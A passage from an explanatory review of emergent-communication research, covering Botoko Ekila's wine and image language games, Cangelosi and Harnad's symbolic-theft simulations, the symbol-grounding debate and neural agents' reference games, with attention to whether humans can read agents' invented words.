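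Agents that lost ten channels halfway through did better on average than agents that had never had them, though results varied a good deal between runs. Botoko Ekila and colleagues conclude that a convention formed before the damage remains useful afterwards. With one lost channel, success was slightly lower than in the corresponding population with 19 channels each, although they describe the damaged populations as better on all three measures. Agents update the means on all their channels, including those with no weight, so they can use other channels when a word loses its main one. This may explain the benefit after heavier damage.

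Constant errors had practically no effect because the similarity formula uses the difference x − μ between a wine's reading and the stored mean. If an agent's sugar sensor always reads 0.1 too high, both values rise by 0.1 and the difference stays the same. But the error could mislead a human reader. This agent's entry for *zapose* would give a mean of 0.237, and anyone who converted that to grams per litre without knowing about the faulty sensor would take the word to mean a much sweeter wine. The agents would still agree perfectly, and conventionality would not reveal the difference between their concepts because it compares only their choice of words.

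### Three words and their readers

The evidence for interpretability comes mainly from three words, each from the vocabulary of "agent 1" in the experiment that produced it. *Zapose* is the easiest to interpret because its entry gives a narrow range for one familiar quantity.

*Demoxu*, from the CLEVR images, is harder to interpret. Three channels have full weight: the object's area in pixels, the area of the rectangle around it, and the share of the image it covers. Typical values are 1,344 pixels for the object and 1,574 for the rectangle. Botoko Ekila and colleagues translate this as an object with a small visible surface that fills most of its bounding box. They then checked the agent's use of the word and found that it referred to small spheres in 73% of cases.

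The entry has no channel for roundness. Nevens and colleagues list all three of its channels under size, and they list separate channels for shape, including one that compares an object's outline with a circle. The shapes in CLEVR are about equally common, so a word for small things in general should refer to spheres about a third of the time. Small spheres probably tend to cover about 1,344 pixels more often than small cubes and cylinders do, so a precise enough area also picks out a shape. In a shorter version of the paper, Botoko Ekila and colleagues say that agents use *demoxu* mainly for "small objects". Someone who inspected the entry would define the word as "small", while someone who decoded it from its uses would define it as "small sphere", and both would mispredict some of the agent's choices.

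Part of the trouble is that agents can send only one word at a time. English speakers can combine "small" and "sphere", but these agents need a separate word for each useful combination. In *Emergence of Linguistic Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems Through Situated Communicative Interactions*, Botoko Ekila (2024) describes a scene in which neither "green" nor "cube" singles out the topic but "green cube" does, and plans to give the agents a grammar for such cases.

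*Bogezi*, from the card transactions, has an entry as simple as that of *zapose*. It lists one channel, with a mean of 0.757 and a standard deviation of 0.002. But that channel is the second component of a principal component analysis, which replaces a table's original columns with weighted mixtures of them, so nobody can tell from the entry what kind of payment *bogezi* refers to. Botoko Ekila and colleagues acknowledge that concepts are interpretable only "up to the interpretability of the input dimensions", and call *bogezi* transparent but not interpretable by humans.

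### Where the readability comes from

The wine and card experiments used the same game, learning rules and concept format, and the agents did about equally well at both. In both, the agents' words depended directly on their measurements, so *bogezi* is as well grounded as *zapose* in the sense of being connected to input. But *zapose* also uses a channel that a person can name. The agents don't use that name, so if someone relabelled the wine columns "channel 1" to "channel 11", every game would turn out the same, but *zapose* would be as obscure as *bogezi*.

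This matches a condition that *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) set out for machine learning in general. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, which rules out models with anonymous inputs. The criterion remains in use, for example in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026). Lipton also warns that a model's weights can look meaningful and still depend heavily on which inputs the designers included. A model may link vaccination with either a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also has data on age and weakened immunity. The warning applies to *demoxu* too. Two of the three channels behind it are in effect the same measurement, since all the images are the same size and the share an object covers is its area divided by a constant. With a different list of channels, the agents might have had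 a word with the same use but a quite different entry.

The designers also chose the format, and named channels would help much less without it. The colour categories of Steels and Belpaeme's agents were hard to put into words even though the channels behind them had names. In a workshop paper in *AI in Language Evolution*, edited by de Boer, Gillain, Beuls and Van Eecke describe agents that play a similar language game, but each concept is a small neural network that takes in the raw pixels of an image. Five agents still learned to communicate about handwritten digits with 91% success and 82% conventionality, but their memories contain no entry like "residual sugar, about 0.137". Since these agents lack both named channels and a simple format, the experiment can't show which loss matters more.

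Some human concepts don't fit this simple format. Nevens and colleagues give the example of "left", which their agent stores as a typical horizontal position, around 170 on a scale where everything below 240 counts as left. To a person, an object at the left edge of the picture is a better example of "left" than one near 170, but for the agent it is a worse one because it is further from the mean. A reader who translated this entry as "left" would therefore be wrong about the clearest cases, though the translation would be right for most objects.

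Invented words can also be readable when the input channels have no names, if the inputs group things as people do. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), five agents invented words for five unfamiliar objects. The agents perceived the objects through a visual embedding space, in which a trained network places images with similar features close together. The vocabulary inherited structure from that space, so English descriptions such as "rock" or "creature" fitted what the objects looked like.

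The agents learned through the game which distinctions helped them tell wines apart. From this they worked out for themselves that a word for sugar was useful, and where medium sweet should begin and end. Playing together also gave them largely the same words. But an agent that sorted wines alone and stored the results in this format would have entries just as easy to look up.

Botoko Ekila and colleagues report no test with human listeners, so how well people can use the entries is an open question. They interpreted three words themselves, while each of the ten agents in each experiment had roughly 50. One test would be to give people the dictionary and ask them to take the listener's place. People who had the measurements could apply the formula and pick the right wine, but they could do that with *bogezi* too. People who had only the picture could not see whether an object covers 1,344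 pixels.

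## Cangelosi's models of symbols grounded in experience

The agents in the colour and wine games had to learn every word from objects in front of them. People can also learn a word from other words. A child who knows what horses and stripes are can learn from one sentence what a zebra is, and then recognise the first one she sees. Angelo Cangelosi, who modelled language with neural networks and robots at the University of Plymouth, worked with Harnad and others on agents that learn in both ways. If agents built their vocabularies this way, a person would have to decode only the basic words and could get the rest from definitions.

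### Toil and theft

In *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft Over Sensorimotor Toil*, Cangelosi and Harnad call learning by trial and error "sensorimotor toil". The learner meets examples of a category, tries a response to each and adjusts according to the feedback. They call learning by being told "symbolic theft". Someone who already has the category describes it in words that the learner has connected to experience. This saves the learner a great deal of effort, and the person giving the description loses nothing. But theft can't be the only way to learn, because a learner who knows none of the words in a description learns nothing from it. Some words must be learned through toil, which is Harnad's answer to the grounding problem.

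Cangelosi and Harnad tested the two methods against each other in a simulated world of mushrooms and foragers. The world is a 20-by-20 grid with 40 mushrooms, ten of each kind. Two visible features determine what a forager should do.

| Black spots on top | Dark stalk | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | do nothing |
| yes | no | eat |
| no | yes | mark the place |
| yes | yes | eat, mark and return later |

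Returning is useful because more mushrooms of the last kind soon grow in the same place. The mushrooms also vary in three other features, which the foragers must learn to ignore.

A small neural network controls each forager. Its input units take in the direction of the nearest mushroom, the mushroom's five features and up to three calls. They feed five hidden units, whose activity is the network's internal representation of the mushroom. The hidden units feed eight output units: two for movement, three for the actions, and three for the calls EAT, MARK and RETURN.

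The foragers improve in two ways. During a lifetime of 2,000 actions, the program compares each response and call with the correct one and adjusts the network's connections to reduce the error. After that, a genetic algorithm imitates natural selection. The 20 most successful foragers out of 100 have five offspring each, with random mutations in their starting connections. Offspring don't inherit what their parents learned about mushrooms.

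For 200 generations, all foragers learned by toil to eat spotted mushrooms, to mark those with dark stalks and to make the matching calls. Cangelosi and Harnad then added a second life stage of 2,000 actions, in which the foragers learned which mushrooms to return to. In this stage, toilers saw a mushroom's features but heard no calls, while thieves heard its call but did not see its features. Ten generations later, the best 20 thieves correctly returned to 54.7 mushrooms on average, compared with 44.1 for the best 20 toilers.

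In another ten runs, each population began with 50 thieves and 50 toilers. In fewer than ten generations, only thieves were left. The two groups competed only for a place among the 20 parents, not for mushrooms, because each forager lived alone in its own copy of the world.

Cangelosi and Harnad suggest that language first gave our ancestors this kind of advantage, but the simulation supports a narrower conclusion. A person can learn about zebras from one sentence, whereas the thieves practised for as long as the toilers and received the same corrections. The thieves probably did better because their input was more consistent. Every mushroom of one kind came with the same call, while a toiler saw three features that varied without helping to identify the kind.

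In *Re: Cangelosi/Harnad Symbols*, a message about the experiment, Cangelosi says that the thieves recognised a "return" mushroom from its features as well as from calls, although they had learned to return without seeing those features. They therefore did not need a call when they found such a mushroom on their own.

### From "horse" and "stripes" to "zebra"

A new word can gain a connection to perception through the words that define it, an effect called grounding transfer. Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad studied it in *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft*, using pictures of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles in various sizes and positions. Ten networks each received the pictures through a "retina" of 49 units and names through six other input units. Both sets of units fed into the same five hidden units.

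The network first trained without names. For each of 256 pictures, it had to produce the largest example of the same shape. Given a small circle on the left, for instance, it had to produce the standard large circle. It then learned to produce the shape's name as well. Between these naming trials, it practised repeating names it received as input.

In the next stage, the networks received no pictures. They received "circle" together with the new word "symmetric" and learned to produce both. They learned "square" with "symmetric" in the same way, and "ellipse" and "rectangle" with "asymmetric". Cangelosi and colleagues then showed them the pictures alone. The networks chose correctly between "symmetric" and "asymmetric" 92% of the time, although they had never received a picture together with either word.

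This is possible because pictures and words share hidden units. By the end of the naming stage, a picture of a circle and the word "circle" both produce hidden activity that leads to the output "circle". Learning that circles are symmetric strengthens the connections from that activity to the output "symmetric". When a picture of a circle later produces similar activity, the network outputs both "circle" and "symmetric".

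Ten control networks skipped the basic names and went straight from sorting pictures to the definitions. They were right 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They may have done better than chance because they had already partly formed the grouping that "symmetric" names. After sorting, and before any network had learned a name, circles were closer to squares in the hidden units' activity (a distance of 0.82) than to ellipses (1.12).

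The zebra experiment is a better test, since it combines an animal with a pattern. The networks learned to name pictures of horses, turtles, stripes and spots. They then learned, from words alone, that "horse" plus "stripes" is "zebra" and that "turtle" plus "spots" is "sportoise", an invented animal. Eight of the ten networks correctly named at least half of the pictures of each new animal, while none of the ten controls did.

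Cangelosi and colleagues report overall success rates of 83% for the trained networks and 7% for the controls. The 7% looks too low, because their own breakdown shows the controls naming the zebra correctly 61% of the time on average and the sportoise 10% of the time. The difference between those two rates suggests that many controls favoured one answer. The trained networks still did much better, because they could tell the two animals apart.

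The definitions are much simpler than English ones. Each switches on two or more names at once, so the networks never had to deal with word order or words like "not". No agent made up the definitions either. Cangelosi and colleagues admit that they arrived as a kind of "Deus ex Machina", whereas in a realistic world they would have to come from someone who already knew the category.

A person who has worked out what an agent means by "horse" and "stripes" can understand a message that uses those words to define "zebra" without seeing a zebra. But if they understand "stripes" differently from the agent, they will misunderstand "zebra" and every other word defined using "stripes".

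### How learning a category changes what an agent perceives

An agent has to treat the members of a category as alike in some way before it can use one name for all of them. Harnad explains this by categorical perception. As people, animals or networks learn to sort things, their internal representations of members of the same category become more alike, and those of members of different categories become less alike.

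*Symbol Grounding and the Symbolic Theft Hypothesis* (Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad, 2002) describes an early demonstration in which a network learned to sort lines by length. The network first learned to reproduce each line, which gave a baseline for how far apart it represented the lines. It then learned to sort them into short, middle and long. This training moved its representations of lines near a category boundary away from that boundary, which separated the categories and drew the members of each closer together. The effect did not appear when the categories were already very easy to separate or too hard to separate.

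For the mushrooms, Cangelosi and Harnad measured the effect in the activity of the five hidden units. Write h_i for the five activity values that mushroom i produces, and m_c for the average of these values over all n mushrooms of category c. The two distances are

within category c: (1/n) Σ_i ‖h_i − m_c‖²

between categories c and d: ‖m_c − m_d‖

The distances within categories fell as the foragers learned to eat and mark, and fell further when they learned to return by toil. The distances between categories also changed.

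| Categories compared | Before learning | After eat and mark | After return, by toil | After return, by theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat and mark | 0.57 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.42 |
| Return and eat | 0.42 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| Return and do nothing | 0.54 | 1.42 | 1.52 | 1.61 |
| Eat and do nothing | 0.42 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.93 |

Most of the separation came from toil in the first life stage. Theft then moved the "return" mushrooms further from the others than toil did. Cangelosi and Harnad take this as a small example of the Whorfian hypothesis, the idea that language affects how the world looks to its speakers. But the thieves' figures appear to reflect the calls they heard. Cangelosi and Harnad report that the thieves' within-category distance was exactly 0, because all ten mushrooms of a kind produced the same call. The comparison may therefore show only that calls are easier to tell apart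 than mushrooms.

The experiment with shapes avoids this difficulty and shows a smaller effect of names. The within-category distance fell from 0.315 to 0.2 while the networks learned to sort the pictures, then to 0.172 when they learned the names. About four fifths of the compression happened before they learned any names.

Categorical perception makes a language easier to decode if the boundaries between categories fall where people would put them. It doesn't guarantee this, because the networks compress any differences that don't matter for the task.

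### Names for actions

A picture of a mushroom or a horse doesn't show what an agent could do with the object. In later work with Thomas Riga, Cangelosi taught robots names for actions rather than objects. *The Grounding and Sharing of Symbols* reports that grounding transfer worked for these names too. The robots learned basic action words directly and could then learn new ones from combinations of them. When a robot hears a definition, it reactivates the internal states for the basic actions and merges them into a new one. Cangelosi compares this process to a mental simulation.

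Cangelosi, Metta and colleagues (2010), in *Integration of Action and Language Knowledge*, set out a research plan for humanoid robots that would develop language along with the ability to handle objects. The meaning of an action word is easier to check in practice, because a person can give the robot the word and watch what it does. With an agent's category for "zebra", a person can only see which pictures the agent accepts.

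### The dispute over whether grounding is solved

People told the agents the correct answers in all of these experiments except those with freely chosen names, described below. Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, considers this a serious shortcoming of supervised learning in general. He begins with Shakey, a robot from the early 1970s that could obey a command to approach a big pyramid in the next room. Shakey connected words to things, but its designers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" meant. Systems that learn from labelled examples find their own way of recognising a pyramid, but Steels says "the semantics are still coming from us humans" because people choose the examples, the words and the categories.

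Steels therefore requires that agents develop distinctions because a task makes them useful, and that they invent and agree on the words themselves. He argues that the colour game meets both requirements, since nobody gives the robots their words, such as *wabado* and *bolima*, or the meanings. He also argues that agents would succeed only by chance if their categories and words did not match, but they succeed almost every time. He calls this the objective test of his claim.

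The test is weaker than he suggests, because agents can succeed while meaning different things by a word, as they did with *va* in the Talking Heads experiments. The direct comparison in the colour simulations is better evidence for shared categories, although the agents' categories matched only within a population.

Steels's claim led the IEEE AMD Newsletter, a publication for researchers studying how robots can develop mental abilities, to invite short replies under the title "The Symbol Grounding Problem Has Been Solved: Or Maybe Not?" Cangelosi (2011) gave his own answer in a longer article, *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*. He agreed that researchers had made much progress on how an agent connects symbols to the world and how a group comes to share them. But he held that hardly anyone had explained how agents could develop relations between symbols, such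 as those of grammar, for themselves.

This matters to Cangelosi because he counts something as a true symbol only if it is part of such a system. Otherwise he considers it a label, comparable to an animal's call. Most models with grammar, he writes, either allow very little of it or assume grammatical categories from the start. He also asked how a robot might ground "if", "the" or "beauty". If the grounding problem was solved, he asked, why had nobody built a robot that could learn language as children do?

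Harnad's objection concerned scale. In *Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (2010) imagines a toy robot with two symbols, "go" and "stop", that moves until it bumps into something. Both symbols are connected to the world without anyone's help, so under a weak enough definition the robot would be a complete solution. To rule out such trivial cases, Harnad requires a system with abilities on the scale of the Turing test, which a machine passes if it can do what people do well enough to be indistinguishable from them. Harnad later applied the same standard to ChatGPT in *Vector Grounding?* and concluded that a system with access only to text remains ungrounded.

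Taddeo and Floridi propose a different standard, the zero semantical commitment condition, under which an agent must not begin with any meanings, whether built in or supplied from outside. They examined eight proposed solutions and found that all of them broke this condition. The colour game comes closer to meeting it than Cangelosi's networks, but its designers still supplied a colour space modelled on human vision and a reason to tell colours apart. Whether Steels is right depends on whether these count as meanings or only as senses and a task.

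People can read an agent's symbols without settling this question. Harnad's toy robot falls far short of his standard, yet anyone can learn its two symbols in a minute. A chatbot doesn't meet the standard either, but people understand its English immediately. Taddeo and Floridi's condition may even make symbols harder to read, because an experimenter who keeps all human meanings out of a system also removes the most obvious reason for its categories to resemble ours.

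### What the experimenters supplied

Cangelosi's models differ in how much the experimenters decided in advance, and the colour game provides a useful comparison.

| Model | Source of the categories | Source of the names |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom toilers and thieves | Experimenters, who set the correct response to each mushroom | Experimenters |
| Shapes and zebras | Experimenters, who set the training answers | Experimenters |
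| Foraging parents and children | Agents, in a world where experimenters decide what is edible | Agents |
| Steels's colour game | Agents, in a colour space chosen by experimenters | Agents |

People could read the call EAT from the start because Cangelosi and Harnad had given it an output unit and trained the foragers to use that unit for edible mushrooms. "Zebra" was readable for the same reason. These experiments show that a network can connect a human category to its input and extend that connection through definitions, but not that agents would arrive at human categories if left to themselves. In their 2002 chapter, Cangelosi and colleagues criticise other models in which researchers write out a list of meanings, such as "John" and "love", and let agents attach signals to them. Unlike those models, the mushroom model connects its meanings to perception, but Cangelosi and Harnad still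 chose the meanings in advance.

Cangelosi's *The Grounding and Sharing of Symbols* describes another foraging model, in which the names arose freely. Its agents had to eat edible mushrooms and avoid toadstools. Parents spoke to their children in two-word utterances, and the children learned the words by imitation. At first the words were random. After many generations of selection for foraging, the population shared a vocabulary in which one word stood for an action, "approach" or "avoid", and the other for a type of mushroom.

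An observer could probably decode these words by watching which mushrooms the agents approached, though no outsider would understand them on sight. The observer could not look the meanings up, because an agent's categories exist only as patterns of activity in its hidden units. The words translate into ordinary English because the agents' survival depended on a distinction that also matters to people. If the experimenters had made mushrooms edible according to a mixture of features that people have no word for, the agents would have had just as much reason to name that mixture.

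## What the language-games literature predicts for neural agents

In the Talking Heads and wine experiments, agents learned under conditions modelled on human communication. Most neural agents learn under different conditions, and researchers in the language-games tradition expect this to affect the codes the agents develop. Van Eecke and Beuls (2020) compare the two approaches in *Re-conceptualising the Language Game Paradigm in the Framework of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Most neural agents in this field learn to communicate through multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents by reward in a shared environment. Van Eecke and Beuls argue that language games are fundamentally compatible with this method. In both traditions, agents communicate to solve a task, and their successes and failures shape what they say next, but researchers usually set up the games differently.

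### The two set-ups side by side

| | Language games | Common neural set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns from a game | The two players, separately | The two players, sometimes as one system |
| What the listener learns from a failure | Which object the speaker meant | Often only that its choice was wrong |
| Roles | Every agent both speaks and listens | One agent speaks and another listens |
| Population | Usually more than two agents | Usually two agents |
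| Does one agent's training signal enter another? | No | In some set-ups |
| New words | Agents can add them at any time | Researchers fix the number of symbols in advance |

The kind of feedback given after a failure matters more in larger scenes. If a listener in a language game picks the wrong object out of ten, the speaker points to the right one, whereas a reward of zero rules out only the object the listener picked and leaves nine candidates.

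Language games also rule out what *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* (2020) calls mind-reading, or access to another agent's internal states. Some neural set-ups allow something close to it. When a message is a list of continuous numbers, the training algorithm can trace the listener's error back through those numbers into the speaker's weights. The speaker learns which way each number should have changed, while a speaker in the naming game learns only that its word failed. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that a continuous channel effectively turns the agents into a single large network. Discrete symbols block this path, although some researchers use continuous approximations of them during training. No algorithm can trace an error back through a person, and Van Eecke and Beuls warn that agents under central control may have trouble with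 partners outside it, including people.

Fixed roles and small populations were the norm in the early neural work. Of the fifteen experiments that Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022) list in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution*, nine used only pairs of agents, and only one had agents swap roles.

Even work that changes most of the other conditions keeps the fixed stock of symbols. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* gives every agent 100 symbols, and the random starting weights give each symbol some initial use, so invention happens only once, before the first game. Van Eecke and Beuls want agents to be able to add words, concepts and grammatical structures when they need them.

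They also want the resulting languages to be as transparent as possible, but at a minimum they require that researchers can properly evaluate what messages do in communication. A code could meet that requirement even if people unfamiliar with it couldn't understand any of it.

### The naming game as reinforcement learning

Van Eecke, Beuls and colleagues (2022) followed this comparison with a case study, *Language games meet multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which they matched the terminology of the two traditions and reformulated the standard naming game as a reinforcement-learning problem. They found that the traditions share their main objectives and use strikingly similar methods, and they attribute the lack of contact between them largely to differences in terminology and experimental design. Botoko Ekila, a co-author, cites the case study for three ways neural experiments differ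 from human conditions: some have only two agents, some don't decentralise learning, and some use agents that can speak or listen but not both. Translating between the traditions is useful for designing experiments, but the case study does not show that the translated game makes neural agents' words more readable.

The word scores in the naming game show how close the methods are. In the terms of reinforcement learning, the object is what the agent observes, a word is an action and success is the reward. Suppose a speaker turns its scores s into probabilities p with the softmax rule that neural networks commonly use, p_w = e^(s_w) / Σ_v e^(s_v). After it sends word a, the reward formula for neural speakers changes the score of each word w by

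Δs_w = η (R − b) (1[w = a] − p_w)

where 1[w = a] is 1 for the word it sent and 0 for every other word. Say the speaker sends *tolu* with probability 0.6 and *miga* with probability 0.4, the step size η is 1, and the pair has been winning half its games. A success with *tolu* raises that word's score by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and lowers the score of *miga* by the same amount. The probability of *tolu* rises from 0.60 to about 0.69. Reward thus weakens a speaker's competing words, much as lateral inhibition does.

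In the naming game, the listener also updates its scores, and it uses them when it is its turn to speak. A neural agent that only listens has no such scores. If an agent uses separate weights for speaking and listening, hearing *tolu* will not affect what it says.

### Five predictions

The language-games literature supports five predictions about neural agents. Its authors state some of them, while others are inferences from their results.

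The first prediction is that local interactions are enough for a population to develop a shared vocabulary. Van Eecke and Beuls state this for the naming game, where they consider the evidence convincing. Extending it to neural agents is an inference from their view that the two frameworks are compatible. Local interactions should be enough because of the same feedback between success and use that made *tolu* the shared word. However, the agents need enough contact with each other. Lipowska and Lipowski (2018), in *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found that their agents typically reached consensus when everyone could interact with everyone else or when the network of contacts was dense enough. The prediction would fail if well-connected neural agents repeatedly failed to agree while learning only from their own games, but did agree once a central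 program gave them information about everyone else's games.

The second prediction is that categories depend on the agents' sensors, surroundings and task, so a person can share the categories only as far as the person shares these. Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023) make the point about sensors in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, noting that the vocabulary in Steels and Belpaeme's colour game depends on how small a difference the agents can perceive. The part about people is an inference. An agent can't build a category on differences it doesn't detect, and it has little reason to keep a category that never helps. Sharing the agents' sensors, surroundings and task makes shared categories possible but doesn't guarantee them, since separate populations of colour agents divided up the same colours differently. Categories that stayed the same when researchers changed the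 sensors or the task would be evidence against the prediction, as would agents that needed only the brightness of an image but kept developing words for kinds of animal.

The third prediction is that agents need compatible use of words to succeed, but not identical inner meanings. Botoko Ekila states that agents share only the forms of words, while the meanings remain tied to each agent. Feedback depends only on which object the listener picks, as the case of *va* showed. The prediction would be wrong if neural agents with different internal categories regularly failed even on objects for which those categories gave the same answer.

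The fourth prediction is that agents that swap roles in a population will develop one common code, while fixed roles or isolated pairs allow private ones. Van Eecke and Beuls ask for agents that swap roles and use what they learn as listeners when they speak. The prediction is an inference from the naming game. Suppose one speaker always says *tolu* and another always says *miga* for the same object. A listener that learns both words wins every game, so no agent can get more reward by changing. If the listener also has to speak, and hearing a word makes it more likely to use that word, the more common word will tend to spread.

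Swapping roles may not be enough when there are only two agents. Lazaridou and Baroni describe pairs that used different codes for the same meanings depending on their role, and report that Graesser, Cho and Kiela obtained a shared code by adding a third agent. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* has since tested the effect of roles in larger populations. It would count against the prediction if a population swapped roles and linked speaking to listening but still kept several codes, or if speakers with fixed roles regularly converged on one code without any other pressure to do so.

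The fifth prediction is that human words appear only if people or human data take part. Van Eecke and Beuls come close to stating this when they write that the languages in these experiments are either human languages learned from a tutor or artificial ones that exist only in the simulation. The "only if" is an inference from Lewis's game, in which reward does not favour the English code over the alternatives. In *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, Galke and Raviv (2024) attribute most of the similarities found between people and large language models (the networks behind chatbots) to the models' training on human data.

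Agents can still match English by chance when there are only two objects and two words, but the odds shrink rapidly as more are added. The prediction would be wrong if agents repeatedly gave many English words their usual meanings without human partners, text or labels.

A message can also be readable without containing human words. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) describes agents that communicated by drawing. People could interpret the drawings when the researchers built a suitable bias into the agents. The researchers weren't sure whether this came from a pretrained image network or from something more general about visual perception. The prediction therefore applies to arbitrary symbols, not to signals that resemble what they stand for.

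### Memory and embodied interaction

Galke and colleagues looked for conditions missing from simulations by identifying where neural agents' results differ from people's. Larger groups of people tend to develop more compositional languages, in which the meaning of a message follows from its parts and how they are combined. Such languages also help people to describe new things. Neural agents had not fully reproduced either effect by 2022. Galke and colleagues suggested that this was because the simulations typically lacked role-swapping and limits on memory.

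Galke and colleagues argue that people can't remember a separate code for every partner, so a larger group has to settle on something more regular. The human experiment they use for comparison had 64 meanings and groups of up to eight people. Memorising a separate message for each meaning from each of eight speakers would mean learning 512 pairs, which is a lot for a person but not for a large neural network. They therefore propose giving the network too little capacity to memorise all the speakers' codes separately.

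Later results support the argument about roles. Galke and Raviv report that linking speaking and listening within each agent restored the effect of group size. Memory has proved harder to limit, since neural networks learn well partly because they have more parameters than they need. A regular code would leave a human reader less to work out, but its parts could be just as arbitrary as before.

Zubek and colleagues object to assumptions that the two traditions share. They argue that most models supply discrete symbols and a channel made for sending them, so they don't explain how symbols arise. The models usually reward only one function of communication, such as describing something the listener doesn't know about, and they reduce meaning to a mapping from signals to things. This criticism extends beyond neural agents, since Zubek and colleagues count Steels and Belpaeme's colour game among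 the extensions of Lewis's game. They recommend models in which agents have bodies, act in a shared environment and use signals to influence each other's behaviour.

In a model by Grouchy and colleagues, mobile robots could hear each other's signals but not see each other. Robots that met produced offspring, so evolution favoured those good at finding one another. In most populations, a robot's signal came to correspond to its position along one dimension. In some populations, the signals of two robots later came to depend on each other, and the whole exchange guided the robots together.

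A dictionary could cover the first of these codes, with an entry for each range of positions. It would be little use for the second, because a reader would need to know how each robot's signal changed in response to the other's. In a reference game, a dictionary captures much more of what a message does. Embodied interaction may therefore make an invented code harder to read, even if it makes the model a better account of human communication.

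### Models built for other purposes

Many researchers who build neural agents can reply that they are not trying to model human language. Lazaridou and Baroni distinguish the scientific aim of understanding how language evolves from the applied aim of making networks more useful by letting them communicate with each other and with people. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) makes a similar distinction. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) treats the origin of human language as one application among several and calls for more realistic simulations of it. Neural agents can also handle realistic images and thousands of possible referents, whereas Lazaridou and Baroni describe the agents in earlier work as simple and largely hand-crafted.

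Van Eecke and Beuls partly accept this reply, writing that unrealistic conditions are not a problem in themselves. Fixed roles and shared training signals may be sensible for a closed team, such as a fleet of vehicles with a single operator, if they improve performance. The reply is weaker when the agents have to work with people. An engineer building such agents can ignore many of the differences between neural agents and human speakers, but the agents still need categories that overlap with people's, a source of human words, and the ability to learn from a partner outside the original team.

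## What neural agents' symbols refer to in images

*Zapose* could mean "medium sweet" because the designers of the wine experiment gave the agents a sugar channel. A neural agent looking at photographs receives thousands of numbers per picture, most of which have no everyday name. None of them is a channel for "dog" or "car", so the agent has to find its own categories. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, tested whether those categories would resemble ours.

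### Photographs of 463 concepts

They used 100 photographs of each of 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, apple and car. The concepts fell into 20 broader categories, such as mammal and weapon. In each reference game, the two photographs showed different concepts, and the speaker chose one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100.

VGG, an image-recognition network that other researchers had trained on labelled photographs, turned each picture into a list of features before the agents received it. These features already reflected human categories to some degree, so the agents did not have to learn those categories from scratch.

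Lazaridou and colleagues tried two speaker designs. The "informed" speaker had a built-in tendency to compare the two pictures feature by feature, while the "agnostic" speaker was a generic network. With either design, the pair of agents won 99% to 100% of its games.

To find out what the symbols referred to, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the concepts by the symbol the speaker most often sent for each, and measured the purity of the groups. Purity is the share of concepts that belong to the most common category in their group. Suppose the speaker uses A for cow, beaver and rifle, and B for sword, bayonet and cannon. If we label A "mammal" and B "weapon", the labels fit five of the six concepts, so purity is 83%.

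The informed speakers' symbols had a purity of 32% to 46%, compared with 15% to 19% when the same symbols were shuffled among the concepts. The agnostic speakers' symbols had a purity of 19% to 21%, compared with 4% to 6% when shuffled. The symbols were therefore somewhat related to human categories, but labeling each symbol with its best-matching category would have given the wrong category for most concepts.

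The agnostic speakers' scores were bound to be low because these speakers used only two symbols, and two labels can't cover 20 categories. Lazaridou and colleagues interpreted the two symbols as a rough division into living and non-living things. This can't be the whole story. If one symbol simply meant "living" and half the concepts were living things, both pictures would fall on the same side of the division in half the games. The listener would then have to guess, and the pair would win only 75% of the time. More generally, a speaker that names the target without regard to the other picture, using K symbols equally often, can win at most

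1 − 1/(2K)

of its games, which is 95% with ten symbols. The agents did better than this with two symbols and with ten, so their symbols must have been at least partly comparative, as in "the one with more of some quality". Someone who had learned that a symbol meant "living" would have been lost when the pictures showed a cow and a beaver.

### Different pictures of the same thing

When both agents see the same photographs, they can rely on any detail, such as a bright corner. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore designed a variant in which the speaker might see a Chihuahua while the listener saw a Boston terrier, with "dog" as the target for both. A bright corner in the speaker's picture doesn't help a listener with a different picture, so in principle the agents can coordinate only on what dogs have in common.

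The agents still won 92% to 100% of their games, and purity rose slightly. The table compares speakers that received features from the same layer of VGG.

| Speaker and vocabulary | Purity, same pictures | Points above chance | Purity, different pictures | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, 100 symbols | 41% | 23 | 45% | 21 |
| Informed, 10 symbols | 32% | 17 | 37% | 19 |
| Agnostic, 100 symbols | 19% | 15 | 23% | 7 |
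| Agnostic, 10 symbols | 21% | 15 | 28% | 12 |

The rise in purity is weak evidence for more general meanings, because the advantage over chance shrank for three of the four speakers. Lazaridou and colleagues nonetheless treat the rise as a sign that the variant worked as intended. Purity rose much more when they also trained the speaker on human labels. They concluded from the unsupervised games that the symbols seemed to capture general conceptual properties rather than low-level visual ones.

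### Agents that match each other but not the pictures

Two years later, Baroni, who had worked on that study, helped overturn this conclusion. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt both games with the informed speaker, ran each 100 times from different random starting weights, and then examined how the agents represented the pictures internally.

An agent represents a picture as a list of numbers, and two agents' numbers can't be compared directly because each agent has its own scale and arrangement. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares the similarities between pictures instead. For each agent, the researcher calculates the similarity between its representations of every pair of pictures. The score is the rank correlation between the two agents' lists of similarities. It is 1 if both agents rank the pairs in the same order,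 around 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The same method can compare an agent's representations with its input.

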